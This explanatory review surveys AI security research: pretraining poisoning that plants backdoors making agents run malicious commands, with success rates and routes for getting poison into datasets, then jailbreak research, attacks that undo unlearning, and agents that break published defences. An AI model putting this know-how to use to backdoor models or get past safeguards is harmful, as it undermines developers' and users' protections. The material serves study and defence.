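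They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. On a single attempt, the figures were 50.9% and 1.8%.

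The format of the poisoned documents also mattered. The successful ones stated the rule as fact, for instance in technical notes. Imitation chats, which Zhang and colleagues had used, reached only 3.2% with the file path.

The attack became much weaker with less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that had reliably produced gibberish. The 250-document result is therefore a poor guide to how much poison is needed to plant a harmful action that survives post-training.

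Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and later results conflict on the effect of size. In the agent experiments, larger models were more vulnerable: success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. But all three models were trained on the same amount of data, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they poisoned pretraining data to make models prefer one brand over another. After supervised fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while their models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

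*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and shows no consistent trend with model size. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

Later training may weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in agents using models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what remained of the backdoor.

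Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It defended publishing the result by arguing that defenders can inspect the data and the model after attackers have committed to their poison. It added that an attacker's main obstacle had always been getting material into the dataset, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. That is a reasonable defence of publication, but it also means that the number 250 matters less in practice than the difficulty of getting any poison in.

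### Getting poison into the dataset

Graf and colleagues estimated this difficulty for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a large sample of crawled pages. They then replaced existing comments in saved copies of these pages with their own text, and 71.9% of the insertions survived conversion to plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

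At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this, but they did not post anything on live websites, where protections against bots could make the real number higher. They also tested only one set of filters.

### Filtering the data

Filters discard most web pages, so they can remove poison without recognising it. Filtering kept 5.5% of pages with the inserted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. But if an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. One that removes 90% only forces the attacker to publish 2,500 documents instead of 250.

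Some kinds of poison are easier to catch than others. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters could find gibberish and that toxicity filters could find some of the jailbreak examples. They think the documents for belief manipulation and context extraction would pass most filters because they are ordinary English. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the data, as some developers do to improve its quality, and found that this removed the gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

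Searching the training data for the planted behaviour itself can also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers consider where text came from as well as what it contains. A developer could strip comments from pages, give less weight to sites that allow anonymous posts, or compare snapshots of a page to flag recently added text. For agents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking actions before they run, for example by restricting what the agent can access or asking a person to approve risky commands. These checks can work even if nobody knows the trigger.

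### Planting harmless backdoors as a test

Zhang and colleagues also took up Anwar and colleagues' suggestion that developers test their own models with harmless poison, for example by planting an innocuous response to a made-up word. Developers could plant several such triggers, each at a different poisoning rate, to learn how much poison it takes for the effect to last through post-training. Researchers could also test detection methods on the resulting models, since the backdoors would be known.

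Such a test could address many of the questions left open by the published experiments, because it would use a full-sized model, a full dataset and the developer's real post-training. Given the later results, it would make sense to vary the number of documents and the complexity of the behaviour as well as the rate. A harmless response would still be an imperfect stand-in for a jailbreak, which safety training is designed to prevent. If any developer has run this test on a commercial model, the results do not appear to be public.

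## Why does he discourage most jailbreak papers, and what does he want instead?

Rando thinks most new jailbreak papers only confirm that language models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which researchers already know. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, he advised researchers to avoid the topic unless they have a very good reason. He would rather they looked for new kinds of weakness, tested defences that are supposed to be robust, or worked on problems clear enough that researchers can tell whether the field is making progress.

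### New vulnerabilities and better exploits

Rando compares jailbreak research to work on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which computer vision researchers competed for slightly higher accuracy. He thinks jailbreak researchers now compete for slightly higher attack success rates.

Rando exempts the early work from this criticism. The first jailbreaks showed that a model's refusals, which he regards as a security feature, fail when a user manipulates the input. Later researchers developed GCG, a method that automatically searches for strings that jailbreak a model, and were surprised that the strings often worked on other models too. Others got one language model to write attacks on another. Rando considers these papers important because they introduced new ways of exploiting models at scale.

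He asks researchers to decide, before they start, whether they aim to find a new vulnerability or just a better way to exploit an old one. His typical example of the second is a paper that takes a method known to work on certain models and creates a variant that performs 5% better. He points out that people who evaluate defences still use the original GCG rather than its slightly stronger successors, which suggests the improvements have been of little use even as tools.

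He wants the field to follow the example of research on buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker take control. The influential papers that followed a famous early one presented either fundamentally different ways to exploit these bugs or defences against them. Researchers did not publish hundreds of variations on the early paper.

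Rando thinks a jailbreak paper at a major conference should break a model or defence that someone claims is robust, avoid repeating known tricks such as role-play or encoding the request, and explore new threat models as products change, for instance in agents or in models that process images as well as text. Getting past a developer's patch with a small change to the attack isn't enough, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. His homepage, *AI Safety and Security*, includes a paper that meets the last criterion. He led it at Meta in 2024, and it is about using images to jailbreak models that process both images and text.

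Some colleagues replied that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that might lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks those people should work on more promising problems where they can. Others said that researchers are poor judges of their own work. He accepts this, and suggests asking outsiders while still planning a project. But outsiders can't always predict what a project will find. Much of GCG's importance came from its strings transferring between models, which nobody could have been sure of when starting the work.

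More recent work on automation strengthens his case. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents more than 30 published attack methods, and the agents produced new methods that outperformed them all, mostly by recombining and tuning the existing ones. If an agent can make this kind of improvement, a person has less reason to spend months on it.

### His own role-play paper

Rando's main example of an overworked topic is role-play, and he co-wrote a paper on it himself. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a model would comply with harmful requests after being steered into a suitable personality, and whether another model could automate the attack. Four people contributed equally to the paper, and Rando was listed last.

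They tested 43 categories of prohibited content. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5% in GPT-4, from 1.4% to 61.0% in Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.9% in Vicuna-33B, an open model. (One sentence in the paper swaps the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna.) GPT-4 also classified the answers, and it missed about a third of the harmful ones in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rates were probably higher. Shah and colleagues left out the specific prompts and informed the companies before publishing. The numbers are now of historical interest because developers have long since replaced all three models.

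The paper's role-play component would probably fail Rando's later tests, but the automation might pass, since in his post he counts using language models to generate jailbreaks among the early advances that mattered.

### Testing a defence that promised more than refusal

Rando's work on unlearning is a better example of what he wants. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in place. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge, so that a jailbreak would have nothing to extract.

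Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this promise on Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot. Rando was again the last author. They compared two unlearning methods with ordinary safety training:

- RMU, the leading method for hazardous knowledge, disrupts the model's internal activations when it recognises a dangerous topic.
- NPO, a general-purpose method, trains the model away from unwanted answers.
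- DPO served as the ordinary safety training. It taught the model to refuse questions on the same topics.

To measure how much knowledge the models retained, they used the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have refused to reply in conversation.

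| Biology score | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before protection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After protection | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After altering activations, with no retraining | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After adding an optimised string to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Ten harmless examples undid about 92% of the drop for RMU and two thirds of it for NPO. With 1,000, all three models recovered completely. The examples came from material that did not overlap with the hazardous topics, so they could not have taught the model the answers. The methods in the last two rows didn't change the model's weights. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights, and unlearning had mostly made it harder to reach, as refusal training does.

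A low benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, only that the model failed to produce the answers under one kind of questioning. Failed attacks are weak evidence too, because the next attack may be better. RMU's developers had reported that GCG did not work against their method, but Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to how RMU works and recovered most of the lost score.

The results have some limits. Łucki and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model's weights, but RMU's developers had only claimed to protect against people who query the model from outside. A model that picks the right option also may not be useful to an attacker. Some of the strings restored most of RMU's score but not its ability to hold a conversation, and others produced a fluent chatbot that was often wrong and overconfident. NPO resisted better than RMU, but its score on a test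 of general knowledge fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU's fell by only one point.

### Small image changes and "harmful" text

Rando and Jie Zhang, who contributed equally, set out the wider problem with Nicholas Carlini and Tramèr in the February 2025 paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They contrast jailbreaks with fooling image classifiers, the problem the field had worked on for the previous decade.

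Suppose a classifier *f* correctly gives the picture *x* the label *y*. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that:

- *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*
- |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1

Anyone can check both conditions. The second rules out trivial attacks, such as replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog.

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of either condition. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker may type anything, because no input should make the model produce harmful text. Some successful attacks are also meaningless. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but nobody learns anything new.

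Rando and colleagues argue that it is still hard to say what a chatbot must never output, even though preventing jailbreaks may seem simpler than defending an image classifier. A classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it, whereas a chatbot just has to withhold instructions for explosives in every context. But an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions.

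They also think the newer problems are harder to solve. With images, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's error and adjust all the pixels to increase it. These automated attacks beat anything people devised by hand. Text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed by small amounts, and nobody has a formula for harm that an attack could optimise. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found stronger jailbreaks than automated methods did. This also hurts defenders, who can't automatically generate the strongest attacks to train against. Researchers have built defences with mathematical guarantees for images, but nobody knows how to do this for "harmful" text.

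*Claudini* compared the agents' attacks with other automated methods, not with skilled human attackers, so it doesn't settle whether people still have the advantage.

Evaluation is also harder. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but these judges can count a harmless answer as a successful attack because it isn't a refusal. An attack may also fool both the model and the judge. A defence that used the same judge to filter its output would automatically get a perfect score. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so researchers also have to measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Many leading models are closed, and companies update them without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a test on the same system.

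Rando and colleagues partly accept the objection that the field has become messier because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They recognise at least two good reasons for research on attacks. One is to expose real security vulnerabilities, where a vague definition of harm is acceptable if the danger is clear and immediate. The other is to advance scientific understanding, for which they recommend narrow, formal problems that let researchers compare results and build on them. They want researchers to state which purpose each paper serves so that reviewers can judge it accordingly.

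The history of the image problem only partly supports this advice. The problem was about as well defined as a security problem can be, yet it remains largely unsolved after ten years. But the clear definition let researchers discover when they were wrong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

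### Are models getting harder to break?

Rando remains pessimistic even though he agrees that newer models are much harder to jailbreak. Typical attacks fail more often, which he calls average-case progress. But he and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that worst-case robustness, or how well a model withstands the strongest available attack, had barely improved. They expect this difference to matter more as models become more capable, because a rare successful attack could then do more damage.

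If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the account before one succeeds, but a persistent attacker still has a much better chance than the 1% chance of a single attempt.

A 2026 test shows clear progress, at least for some developers. The research organisation FAR.AI combined known jailbreaks into about 1,500 attacks and tried them on four leading models, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them all. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, spending less than $300 on each. FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees a refusal, changes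 the prompt and tries again, so this was not a test of the worst case.

### Are layers of safeguards enough?

Companies now add filters and other checks around a model instead of relying on its refusals alone, hoping that an attack that gets past one layer will fail at the next. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, a research digest, describes probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to spot misuse from a model's internal activations. Anthropic's probes did well in red-teaming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Google DeepMind worked on cyberattacks, which the digest describes as the harder problem, and existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

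The remaining failures can have serious consequences. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't rigorously test a complicated, secret system. The field may then be unable to tell whether its understanding of security is improving. They cite other areas of security where excluding researchers led to serious breaches. Rando made a similar argument in 2022 against the secrecy of Stable Diffusion's filter.

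A company could answer part of this concern by giving independent testers detailed access without publishing its safeguards. Those testers would need to design attacks for the particular system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and 13 co-authors including Tramèr and Carlini, makes this point and criticises the usual practice of testing defences against a fixed list of attacks or against weak automated methods designed without the defence in mind.

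Rando now works at Anthropic, one of the companies that rely on layered safeguards. On his homepage, he describes his job as identifying emerging threat models for language models, but he gives no details of any tests on Claude. His best-known research there is the 250-document poisoning study. It fits his advice fairly well, because it changed researchers' estimate of what an attacker needs instead of raising the success rate of a known attack.

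### Can AI agents break defences by themselves?

AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini led, is an example of the well-defined research Rando recommends. It tests whether an AI agent can break published defences for image classifiers. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed limit so that the classifier mislabels them. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level, so nobody needs to judge whether an output is harmful.

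Carlini and colleagues wanted a benchmark that measures real research work rather than a simplified substitute. They started with almost every paper posted to a large preprint site over ten years and narrowed these down to defences with public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run, even after several hours of effort. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 defences rewritten as exercises for students.

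The first version, from March 2025, tested models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues added stronger results in the version they presented at the ICML conference later that year.

| Attacker | Student exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

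Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 were nearly equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. A benchmark made only of exercises would have missed most of the difference between them. (The 13% is approximate, as the first version gives the count as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 in another.)

Many of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real implementations into a form it could work with, and broke 11. No model in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that release. A low score could therefore reflect trouble with messy code more than an inability to devise attacks.

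The highest published scores are still the 37% and 87% from 2025. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *Claudini* still quoted the original 21% and 75% in 2026. These scores are too old to show what current agents can do. Carlini and colleagues had hoped the benchmark would give early warning that models were learning to attack other AI systems, but it can only do that if someone keeps running it on new models.
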